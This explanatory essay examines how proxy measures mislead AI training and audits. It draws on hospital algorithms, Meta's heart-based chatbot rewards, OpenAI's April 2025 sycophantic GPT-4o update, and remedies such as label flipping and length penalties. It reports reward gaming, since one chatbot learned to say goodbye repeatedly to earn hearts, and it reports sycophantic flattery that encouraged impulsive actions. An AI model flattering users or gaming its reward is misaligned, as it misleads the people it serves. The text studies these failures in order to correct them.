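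Patients have died because doctors trusted a proxy. People with irregular heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die, so doctors gave them drugs to suppress the irregular heartbeats. The drugs did suppress them, but when the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared two of these drugs with a placebo, 63 of the 755 patients taking a drug died within about ten months, compared with 26 of the 743 taking the placebo.

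One response is to use several early measurements together. In *The Surrogate Index* (2019), Athey, Chetty and colleagues combine an experiment too recent to have long-term results with older records that contain both the early measurements and the eventual outcome. They use the records to predict the outcome from the early measurements, and call this prediction the surrogate index. The difference in the average index between the treated and untreated groups estimates the long-term effect. For a job-training programme in California, employment over the first six quarters was enough to estimate the effect on employment over nine years.

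The method rests on three assumptions:

1. The experiment assigned the treatment at random, or as good as at random given what the researchers recorded.
2. The treatment affects the outcome only through the early measurements.
3. The early measurements predict the outcome in the same way in the records and in the experiment.

The assistant with two tones shows how the index can fail. An auditor with old records of cautious answers would find that 80% of users who gave a thumbs-up ended with a correct sheet, as did 40% of the rest. Since 70% of users give the confident version a thumbs-up, the index would predict that 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 40% = 68% of its users end with a correct sheet. That is a gain of eight points, when the truth is a loss of nine. More measurements of how much users liked the answer would not correct the prediction, but measuring whether they tested the formula might, because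 the confident tone did its damage by making them less likely to test it.

### Health cost in place of health need

A well-known case of a misleading proxy in machine learning comes from American hospitals, which use commercial software to pick patients for extra care. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one such algorithm in *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations*. The hospital wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but the algorithm predicted how much each patient would cost, on the reasonable assumption that sick people cost more.

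Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, probably because they had worse access to care and received different treatment. The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups and didn't use race as an input. But at the score that automatically qualified patients for the programme, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing this gap would raise the Black share of patients who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

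They also trained new algorithms on the same data, each to predict a different target. In the highest-risk group, 14.1% of patients were Black when the target was cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The choice of target nearly doubled the share, and predicting cost more accurately would not have corrected the difference.

The same proxy could also mislead an audit of people. A nurse who chose patients by how ill they were would give illness the same weight in Black and white patients. An auditor who used cost as the outcome would criticise the nurse for favouring Black patients, even though the nurse had the right target.

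### Five ways a proxy can differ from its target

Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, sort such failures into five kinds. They write about algorithms that assist human decisions, but the categories carry over to the spreadsheet assistant:

| Problem | Example |
|---|---|
| Measurement error | A user gives a thumbs-up to a formula that looks right but is wrong. |
| Intervention effects | A request looks easy only because the user happened to choose a good answer to it. |
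| Selective labels | The logs record what happened with the chosen answer but not with the other one. |
| Selection bias | Users choose cautious answers mainly for hard requests, so the logs contain few cautious answers to easy ones. |
| Confounding | Experienced users prefer cautious answers and also fix mistakes themselves. |

Measurement error can arise anywhere, but the other problems arise only when the decision under study affects the outcome. An auditor can largely avoid those problems by assigning answers at random. Random assignment does not reduce measurement error, because a user who is given a formula at random can be just as wrong about it as one who picked it.

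Measurement error is also the hardest of these problems to detect. Guerdan and colleagues point out that researchers can't check a proxy against the real target in existing data if nobody recorded the target. Five of the methods they review, all designed to combine human and machine judgement, assume that the proxy and the target are the same.

A thought experiment from Chouldechova and colleagues is an easy and useful place to start. We imagine an oracle that predicts the proxy perfectly, then consider what would still worry us. If the oracle predicted exactly which spreadsheet answers will get a thumbs-up, we still wouldn't know which formulas are right. We would have far less to worry about if it predicted whether the totals will be correct next month.

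### Hearts, clicks and return visits

Companies that run AI assistants have many proxies to choose from because they can record what users do. For some proxies, it is unclear whether a higher value indicates a better or worse outcome. A user may return the next day because the assistant was useful, or within ten minutes because a formula it wrote failed. A user who has learned to write the formula herself may not return at all. Clicking on a suggestion can mean that the user wants to read it properly, as with the programmers who accepted code and then deleted it.

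*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta used one such signal, the heart that users of its Meta AI chatbot can add to an answer. Meta trained a reward model to predict which answers would receive a heart. It chose hearts because there were enough of them, their meaning seemed clear, and people who gave them were more likely to keep using the chatbot. When a user's share of hearted answers on the first day was ten percentage points higher, the odds of that user being active in the second week were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs-ups.

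The link between hearts and return visits is weaker evidence than it looks. People who like a chatbot will both give hearts and return, even if the hearted answers didn't bring them back. The researchers controlled for first-day use of the chatbot, but not for how much people liked it. Ten percentage points is also a very large difference, since only about one answer in a thousand receives a heart.

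The team then trained three versions of a Llama 3 70B model, with no weight, a small weight or a larger weight on predicted hearts. The helpfulness and safety rewards stayed the same. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| | No weight | Small weight | Larger weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in rate of hearts | | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
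| Unsafe answers on safety tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase amounts to about 280 extra hearts per million answers. Han and colleagues report no change in retention from this experiment, so whether more hearts lead to lasting satisfaction remains untested. Even if the link between hearts and retention were entirely causal, 280 extra hearts per million answers would raise the odds of returning by only about 0.02%, which is too small for an experiment of this size to detect.

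The reported 16% fall in the helpfulness score means little as a percentage because the zero point of a reward score is arbitrary. The difference of 0.25 is easier to interpret. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, it gives a predicted chance of about 56% that annotators would prefer an answer from the original version. Those annotators are raters too, so this compares one proxy with another. It does suggest that the hearts and the annotators' preferences reflected different things.

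The goodbyes show how a proxy can go wrong without anyone making an error of judgement. Users tend to give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, when the chatbot is also likely to say goodbye. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart, which could happen even if no user liked the word itself. The version with the larger weight learned to end conversations early, and sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user who was typing gibberish. An auditor who used hearts as the outcome would give "bye" a positive outcome weight of around 0.7 (the natural logarithm of 2) and would fault raters who saw no value in it.

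Most other answers changed in tone. The chatbot became more cheerful, and the rate of hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The reward model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, but it predicted hearts very well. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in the rate of hearts. This supports the claim that the model is a solid proxy for hearts, which is narrower than Han and colleagues' conclusion that hearts are "a solid proxy for user satisfaction". They seem aware of the difference, since they also advise checking factuality, helpfulness and safety separately before releasing a model, and warn that the heart score alone mainly captures positive tone.

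### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI made a similar mistake with GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. It finished releasing an update on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

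Before the release, OpenAI had compared the model with the old one in a test on a small number of users. Measurements in such tests include thumbs-up ratings, preferences between two answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. The results looked good. The automated evaluations also looked good, but none of them measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' ratings and released it.

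The test with users was very unlikely to reveal the problem, because it measured success in much the same way as the new training signal. If people give more thumbs-ups to flattery, a model trained on thumbs-ups will flatter them, and a test that counts thumbs-ups will show an improvement. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments on advice, participants rated the flattering model's answers 9% higher, which makes this plausible.

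OpenAI's account is a company's early explanation of its own failure, and it includes no figures. It also names changes to memory and newer data as possible contributors, so we can't tell how much of the flattery came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily instead. That would help only if users eventually notice the harm, and a user whom an assistant talked out of apologising to a friend may remain satisfied for years.

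### Two labels that researchers threw away

Proxies can also fail because of how researchers build them from records. While assembling their large collection of real-world judgements, Spangher and colleagues built two labels that seemed sensible and later stopped using them.

One proxy came from mathlib, a library of computer-checked mathematics to which volunteers submit proofs. The researchers wanted to know which submissions met the reviewers' standards. Reviewers rarely use the formal "changes requested" button and instead comment on particular lines, so the researchers counted a submission as good if it received no such comments. They balanced the good and bad submissions by size, type, year, subject and the author's standing in the project.

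The label was circular because it was defined by whether a submission had any comments, and those comments were also the evidence that the submission had broken the library's norms. Every "bad" submission had at least one comment about norms, with an average of 3.9, and every "good" one had none. Simple traces of the review process, such as how many times the author had revised the submission, also predicted the label well.

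Spangher and colleagues switched to using the maintainers' acceptance of a submission as the proxy, but this also needed cleaning. In the subset of the data they finally used, 504 of the 985 rejected submissions had closed without review, often because they conflicted with other changes or were unfinished. The researchers removed these 504 because nobody had judged the mathematics.

The other label came from public comments on proposed US federal regulations. Agencies publish responses, and the researchers matched these to the comments. At first they counted a comment as successful if the agency reported changing the rule in any matched response. But a comment with more matched responses has more chances to succeed. If each response had an independent 20% chance of reporting a change, whatever the comment's merit, a comment with one response would succeed 20% of the time and one with five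 would succeed 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵). In the real data, the number of responses alone predicted the label with an AUC of 0.695. Labeling each comment by the majority of its responses instead reduced the AUC to 0.589.

A company could easily repeat this mistake by counting a conversation as successful if the user gave a thumbs-up at any point. Vague answers that force people to ask again would make conversations longer and give users more chances to leave a thumbs-up, so the auditor would wrongly conclude that vague answers help users.

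Another weakness of the majority label is that a comment's text no longer helped to predict its success when Spangher and colleagues compared comments on the same set of proposals (0.498, where 0.5 is guessing). Whether an agency changed a rule seems to have depended mainly on the rule. Similarly, a user's success may depend mainly on the request, so the spreadsheet audit compared answers to the same request.

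Votes also depend on when an answer was posted. In about 412,000 pairs of answers to the same question on a mathematics forum, the earlier answer had the higher score 67% of the time, and the longer answer only 53%. Early answers may be better, but they also have more time to collect votes. An auditor who used votes as the outcome without recording posting times would attribute some of the advantage of being early to other features that early answers share.

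### Errors that raters and proxies share

The spreadsheet example shows what these failures do to an audit. Suppose its outcome weights are right for the real benefit too, so that 0.75 of the raters' weight on confidence is unexplained. With the same choice weights, 0.8 for confidence and 0.6 for accuracy, but a proxy in place of the benefit, the auditor would calculate

0.8 − 0.6 × (proxy's weight on confidence / proxy's weight on accuracy)

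The result depends heavily on the proxy:

| Outcome measure | Weight on confidence | Weight on accuracy | Unexplained weight on confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real benefit | 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.75 |
| Thumbs-up just after reading | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Rating on the next day | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| No error report | −0.4 | 1.2 | 1.0 |

If the auditor uses thumbs-ups as the proxy for the outcome, raters appear not to overweight a confident tone. A user who has just read an answer containing a formula hasn't used the formula yet, and neither has the rater, so the assistant's confident tone misleads both. Collecting more thumbs-ups wouldn't help, because every sample would contain the same error. A finding of no overweighting is therefore weak evidence when the proxy is another quick reaction to the same text.

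Error reports are biased in the opposite direction. If people complain about a mistake more readily when the assistant sounded certain, confident answers will attract more reports than their errors warrant, and the auditor will overstate the raters' overweighting of confidence by a third. Even raters whose weights were correct, at 0.1 and 1.2, would appear to overweight confidence by 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5.

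The next-day rating shares only part of the raters' error, because by the next day some users have found that the formula fails, while others are still judging the answer by its tone. An auditor who uses this rating will find overweighting but underestimate it. So if an auditor has good reason to think that a proxy shares the raters' weakness and still finds a gap, the true gap is probably larger. A positive result is therefore more convincing when the proxy is biased toward the feature than when it is biased against it.

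### How to check a proxy

The most direct check is to follow some users until the real outcome is known. The auditor assigns answers at random, records the proxy for everyone, and after a month checks the totals in a random sample of the spreadsheets. In the invented comparison of tones, checking about 475 spreadsheets per tone would give an 80% chance of detecting the nine-point difference in correct sheets. The auditor can then compare the effect of a confident tone on thumbs-ups with its effect on correctness among the same users.

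Comparing the two effects is better than testing Prentice's criterion by looking only at users who gave a thumbs-up. Random assignment makes the full groups alike, but the people who like a cautious answer may be more skilled than those who like a confident one. The follow-up should also include as many of the sampled users as possible, because those who abandoned a failed sheet are the least likely to reply to a survey. It should be repeated after the assistant changes, because a heart after a goodbye no longer indicates the same thing once training rewards goodbyes.

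When few or no users can be followed for long, several proxies with different flaws are better than one. Guerdan and colleagues recommend training a model on one proxy and checking whether it also predicts the others. They also suggest checking that a proxy doesn't track something it shouldn't. For example, a measure of whether the formula worked shouldn't rise when the only change to an answer is a friendlier greeting.

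Such proxies can support each other, as they do in Obermeyer and Mullainathan's study of heart-attack testing, *Diagnosing Physician Error with Machine Learning*. The study used a missing screening test as a sign that the doctor hadn't suspected a heart attack. Among untested high-risk patients, 4.9% of those without an electrocardiogram had a serious heart problem or died soon afterwards, as did 6.6% of those without a blood test for heart damage. Neither missing test proves that the doctor suspected nothing, but both rates are well above the 2% at which guidelines call for action. The comparison of emergency shifts supported the same conclusion without relying on either proxy.

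The number of proxies matters less than how different their errors are. Thumbs-ups, hearts and side-by-side preferences all record how an answer strikes someone who has just read it, so their agreement adds little evidence. OpenAI's expert testers, whose judgements had different flaws, disagreed with the users' ratings. That disagreement was a reason to investigate before the release, even though nobody yet knew which was right.

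With imperfect proxies, the auditor should check whether they agree on the direction of the gap before estimating its size. In the spreadsheet example, the next-day rating gives an unexplained weight of 0.5 and the error reports give 1.0. The rating probably favors confident answers, and the error reports probably penalize them too much. The auditor can therefore say with some assurance that raters overweight confidence, and more tentatively that the true figure is between 0.5 and 1.0. The thumbs-ups show no gap, but they are weak evidence against this. The auditor has to write down each proxy's likely flaw before seeing the results, because otherwise it becomes too easy to dismiss whichever proxy conflicts with the others.

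The auditor can also calculate how wrong a proxy would have to be to overturn the finding. If the outcome weight on accuracy is 1.2, the gap disappears when the weight on confidence reaches 1.6. The confidence weight estimated from the next-day rating is 0.6, so that rating would have to understate the benefit of a confident tone by 1.0, and there is more reason to think it overstates the benefit. If the proxies disagree about the direction, averaging them won't show which is right, and the money is better spent on opening more spreadsheets.

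## What can be done about an overweighted feature?

The auditor can open enough spreadsheets to establish that raters give confidence a weight of 0.8 when its benefit to users, relative to accuracy, justifies only 0.05. The company can then change the labels, adjust the score it derives from them, change how raters work, or train on something other than first impressions.

### Changing the labels

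A company can look for pairs in which raters seem to have chosen on the basis of the feature, then remove those pairs or flip their labels. Movva and colleagues tried flipping labels on Chatbot Arena, where voters tend to reject refusals even when the request is toxic. They flipped the labels of up to 1,000 pairs in which their refusal feature was most active, then trained a reward model on the result. On RewardBench 2, which tests whether reward models score good answers above bad ones, accuracy on the safety questions rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would give 25%. Accuracy on everything else, including maths and following instructions, stayed within the original model's margin of error.

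The remedy is cheap because it needs no new raters. But the corrected reward model still failed more than half of the safety questions, and Movva and colleagues didn't train a chat system with it. Flipping a small number of labels can also have a large effect. When they recalculated the Chatbot Arena rankings with flipped labels, 16 of 30 AI models moved by at least 50 points, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points, overtaking Gemini 1.5 Pro.

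Reversing every label is too blunt for a feature like confidence, though it makes sense when one answer is plainly unacceptable. In 100 pairs of equally accurate spreadsheet answers, where one answer is a unit more confident than the other, raters choose the confident answer 69 times, whereas the justified weight of 0.05 implies about 51. The company could flip 18 of those 69 labels or remove about 36 of them. Flipping all 69 would teach the reward model to penalize confidence. A safer method is to have an expert test both formulas in the doubtful pairs and relabel only those in which the confident answer was wrong.

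Bharadwaj and colleagues added new pairs without changing the existing labels. They found pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, such as jargon, and asked GPT-4o to rewrite the rejected answer to include it. In each new pair, the original winner is labeled as better than the rewritten loser. They mixed these pairs with ordinary ones from Chatbot Arena and trained four existing reward models further on the mixture.

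After this training, the reward models disagreed with the majority of human raters on 32.5% of the test pairs, down from 39.4%. Nearly all of the improvement came from vagueness, where disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points, and jargon, where it fell by 17.1. Disagreement fell by only 3.4 points for length, and it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. Scores on RewardBench, an earlier version of the benchmark, hardly changed, but Bharadwaj and colleagues call it a coarse measure of usefulness.

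They attribute the two increases to overcorrection, since the reward models had favoured lists about as often as people did and sycophancy slightly less often. The design makes overcorrection likely because the feature is always in the losing response of each new pair. A developer who wants a reward model to ignore a feature could add it to the winning response in half of the new pairs and to the losing response in the rest.

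Success here means agreement with human raters, so the method can repair a reward model that exaggerates preferences in the labels, but it can't repair mistaken labels. If lists don't help users, the increased disagreement with raters over lists might even be an improvement.

### Correcting the score

Another approach keeps every label and removes the feature's influence from the result. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, add style to the Bradley-Terry formula that ranks AI models:

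P(A's answer wins) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + …)

Each β is the strength of an AI model, each z is a difference in style between the two answers, and each γ is the weight voters give that difference. The style features are length and the numbers of headings, lists and bold phrases. For length, z is the difference divided by the total, so answers of 500 and 520 words give 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 words give 0.33. The ranking uses only the β's. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) describes it as an estimate of what voters would prefer if every model wrote in the same style.

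The correction moved GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini below most of the leading models of the time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place on hard prompts. Length mattered far more than formatting. *WorldPM* (2025) found the same when it applied a similar control to tests of preference models. The controlled ranking has been the site's default since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena* (2026).

The control needs only the votes and the texts, but its results depend on which features the analyst thought to include. When LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added emotional tone and emojis, the ranking changed again. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick dropped, and Claude 3.7 rose. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of a French voting site, warns against treating the strength that remains after the control as pure skill. The weights also vary between groups of votes. *RSI Arena*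 estimated the weight on length at 0.17 (−0.04 to 0.37) in one stage of voting and 0.39 (0.24 to 0.56) in another, so a correction fitted to one set of voters may be wrong for the next.

A larger problem is that full control treats the feature as worthless. Li and colleagues acknowledge that length may correlate with quality, for example when a longer answer explains its reasoning step by step. Removing the whole effect of length would then penalize good explanations.

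An auditor who has outcome weights can subtract only the unexplained part of the raters' weight on a feature. For the spreadsheet answers, subtracting the unexplained 0.75 from the weight on confidence leaves a score of 0.05·confidence + 0.6·accuracy, which is half the outcome score. This restores the right proportions without treating confidence as useless. It still assumes that the auditor measured both features well and that the weights apply to answers the assistant hasn't written yet.

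### Helping raters judge

Both approaches so far correct labels after raters have given them. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues instead tried to change how people choose. They taught participants a simple game in which a delivery vehicle loses a point for each move, gains a point for each coin and 50 for reaching its goal. The participants then compared pairs of short routes.

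People can judge a route by the points it collects or by the quality of its decisions. The two can conflict, just as buying a lottery ticket is a poor decision even if the ticket wins. The researchers randomly assigned people to groups and tried to move each group towards one standard by showing them the relevant figure, training them to work it out, or rewording the question.

| Change | People per group | Towards points collected | Towards quality of decisions |
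|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the figure | 39 to 43 | Clear effect | Clear effect |
| Training, same game | 10 | Clear effect | Clear effect |
| Training, then a different game | 10 | Clear effect | No effect |
| Rewording the question | 9 | Small effect | Too small to distinguish from chance |

The more demanding training failed to carry over, and participants in that group reported more trouble concentrating. Rewording the question is the easiest change, but it can backfire. In a version of the game that involved chance, asking "Which path do you prefer to start with?" moved people significantly towards a standard the researchers hadn't intended.

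The samples are small, and the statistical tests compare individual labels, so they probably overstate how certain we can be that the results apply to new people. Labels that follow the intended standard also don't guarantee a better system. Training people to count points changed their labels as planned, but the reward functions learned from those labels performed comparatively poorly.

The spreadsheet company could do the equivalent of displaying the figure by running both formulas and showing raters the results. It could also give raters practice with feedback, or ask them which answer is more likely to produce correct totals. But the participants in the game knew exactly how to score points, whereas raters of AI answers often go wrong because they lack a fact, and asking them a different question doesn't give them that fact. And if the company trains raters to distrust confident answers,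 their labels will reflect that lesson even if it is wrong, so the company can't use those labels as independent evidence that the lesson is right.

### Asking later, or recording outcomes

Raters can also learn the facts by experiencing the consequences before they give a rating. Liang and colleagues simulated the consequences to avoid a long wait, then asked for a rating, and people made better purchases with an assistant trained this way. The rating still comes from the customer, so it can reflect politeness and other things that a record of success alone would leave out.

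Whether this is practical depends on how easily the consequences can be determined. A company can run a formula in seconds, and a shop knows whether a television has 8K resolution, but nobody can reliably simulate what happens to a friendship after someone decides not to apologise. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture processes with many stages. If a language model predicts the consequences and also overweights confidence, the delayed rating will repeat the original mistake.

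A company can also train on recorded outcomes instead of ratings. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta did this for a tool that suggests new wording for Facebook adverts. Advertisers had long tested several texts with the same image, title and target audience. The researchers paired these texts and marked the one that people had clicked on more often as the winner. They then trained a reward model on the pairs in the usual way, so only the source of the labels changed.

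A ten-week trial randomly assigned 34,849 advertisers to the resulting model, AdLlama, or to one trained to imitate selected adverts. Click-through rates were 6.7% higher with AdLlama. The reported p-value of 0.03 implies a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 13%, so the gain is probably real but its size is uncertain. Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more advert variations.

The comparison model had learned by imitation, not from preference labels, so the trial doesn't show that outcomes are a better training signal than raters' choices. The trial also measured clicks, which AdLlama had learned to attract. Jiang and colleagues say clicks are only a proxy for purchases, which were too rare to use. The training pairs may also contain some bias, because Meta's system favours the variants that perform best, and different people may have seen the two texts in a pair. *CTR-Driven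 Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization* (2025) has a similar aim but measures each text by its gain in clicks over an advert written by a person.

Outcomes are unusually easy to collect for adverts, since thousands of people see each one and either click or don't. An answer about a user's spreadsheet has one reader, and the result may take a month to appear. Most assistants will have too few recorded outcomes to replace preference labels, though a few hundred may be enough to correct the weight on one or two features.

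### When the problem moves to another feature

AdLlama tended to write long adverts, so Jiang and colleagues subtracted a penalty for length from its reward. Developers often do this, but *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that suppressing one feature can push a system towards another. The argument has four steps:

1. Features such as length, confidence and sycophancy tend to occur together, and each carries some information about quality, so preference labels can't fully separate their influence.
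2. A developer measures how much a reward model relies on length in an existing set of answers and subtracts that amount. In those answers, the reliance on length falls to zero and the reliance on other features stays the same, simply because of how the calculation works.
3. Training then produces new answers, in which the features occur in different combinations. With length no longer rewarded, the system can raise its score through whatever the reward model still favours.
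4. Tests on the existing answers therefore can't reveal whether the developer removed the bias, moved it to another feature or removed something useful.

Suppose a reward model gives length and confidence a weight of 1 each, measured in standard deviations. In the starting system's answers, the two have a correlation of −0.5 because longer answers have more room for caveats. If the features follow bell curves and the penalty for moving away from the starting system has a strength of 1, training raises average confidence by 1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 standard deviations. If the developer removes the reward for length and leaves the weight on confidence unchanged, training raises average confidence by a full standard deviation, because it no longer favors longer answers, which tend to be less confident.

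The proof of the fourth step uses four starting systems with the same reward model and the same correction. All measurements on the existing answers are identical across the four systems, even those that include each answer's true quality. After training, one system simply improves, one improves but leans more on another feature, one leans on another feature without improving, and one gets worse because the correction went too far.

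They also demonstrated the problem with a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, by subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points of reward per 100 tokens (pieces of words). At the highest penalty, average response length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Its confidence also became a poorer guide to whether it was right. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a developer who tested only those would have missed the damage.

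Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed where they had been before training, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. Whether the extra confidence explains the errors is less clear. The penalty may have lowered accuracy directly, for instance by discouraging the model from working through a question before answering. The researchers also set the penalty's size by hand instead of estimating it from the reward model, so a smaller penalty might do less harm.

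Sycophancy didn't change significantly in this experiment, but it could in others. The researchers analysed 14,375 answers to people whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault in a quarrel. Answers that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, so a length penalty might favour them.

*Reward Bias Substitution* recommends testing the answers a system produces after the correction. The developer briefly trains a system with the corrected reward model, or uses that model to pick the best of several sampled answers, and does the same with the uncorrected model. The developer then compares the two sets of answers on quality and on at least length, confidence and sycophancy. The comparison should cover two or more starting systems from different families, because the same correction can help one and harm another. The developer should also report whether the correction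 changed the overall scale of the scores, because larger scores give the reward more influence on training.

None of the 30 published corrections in the paper's survey came with all this evidence. Five reduced true quality in at least one setting, and twelve of the others improved it but didn't track enough other features. Passing the test wouldn't rule out a shift to an unmeasured feature. The test also requires a measure of true quality, so the spreadsheet auditor would have to collect new outcomes for the retrained assistant's answers.

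### Is it paternalistic to override a preference?

All of these remedies except the changes for raters and the delayed ratings replace what people chose with something else. A user could object that the company shouldn't decide which answers are good for her. This objection is much stronger for users' votes on answers to their own questions than for paid annotators' labels. It may not apply to the flipped Chatbot Arena labels, because refusing a toxic request could protect someone other than the voter, and protecting others isn't paternalism.

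One option is to let users' preferences determine style, such as whether they get lists or paragraphs, and to use evidence about outcomes to determine substance, such as which formula they get. Movva and colleagues tested part of this idea. They fitted a general model of preferences, then used up to 16 conversations from each annotator to estimate that person's taste for lists or paragraphs. This improved predictions of the person's other choices by up to 1.1%. The gain is small, but it came from a single feature and a handful of labels. The researchers chose not to personalise political or value-laden features, partly because that could trap users in echo chambers.

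Style and substance aren't always separable, and confidence is especially hard to classify. A user may reasonably prefer a blunt or cheerful assistant, but she also uses how certain it sounds to decide whether to check the formula, so its tone should reflect how likely it is to be right. Brevity can also affect substance if a short answer leaves out an exception that matters to her. The company can address much of the objection by telling her that the short version omits a warning and letting her choose.

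Evidence about outcomes is least able to justify correcting a feature's weight when people disagree about what a good outcome is. A company that trained its assistant to make users apologize more often would be imposing a view of how people should handle quarrels, which such evidence couldn't justify. The company could instead ask users at the start whether they want comfort or criticism.

### Matching the remedy to the finding

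The right remedy depends on why the gap exists as well as how large it is.

| What the audit finds | What it justifies |
|---|---|
| The reward model favours the feature much more than raters do | Adding edited counterexamples and keeping the labels |
| Raters choose badly in a group of pairs where an expert can establish the better answer | Relabelling those pairs |
| The gap shrinks when raters learn which answer is correct | Showing raters the facts, or asking for ratings after use |
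| The gap remains when people know the facts and are choosing for themselves | Leaving the preference alone, or making it a setting |
| Raters can't learn the facts in time, but the company can record the real outcome | Training partly on outcomes, or subtracting the unexplained weight |
| A ranking of AI models changes when style is held equal | Publishing both rankings |
| Outcome proxies disagree about the direction of the gap | Collecting better outcomes before changing the training |

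The best first step for the spreadsheet company is to show raters what each formula produces. If raters can see that a formula fails, they should give accuracy more weight. That would close the gap without penalizing a confident tone, which is sometimes deserved. The company would then collect new labels, refit the choice model and check the retrained assistant's answers, including how many of its confident formulas are wrong.
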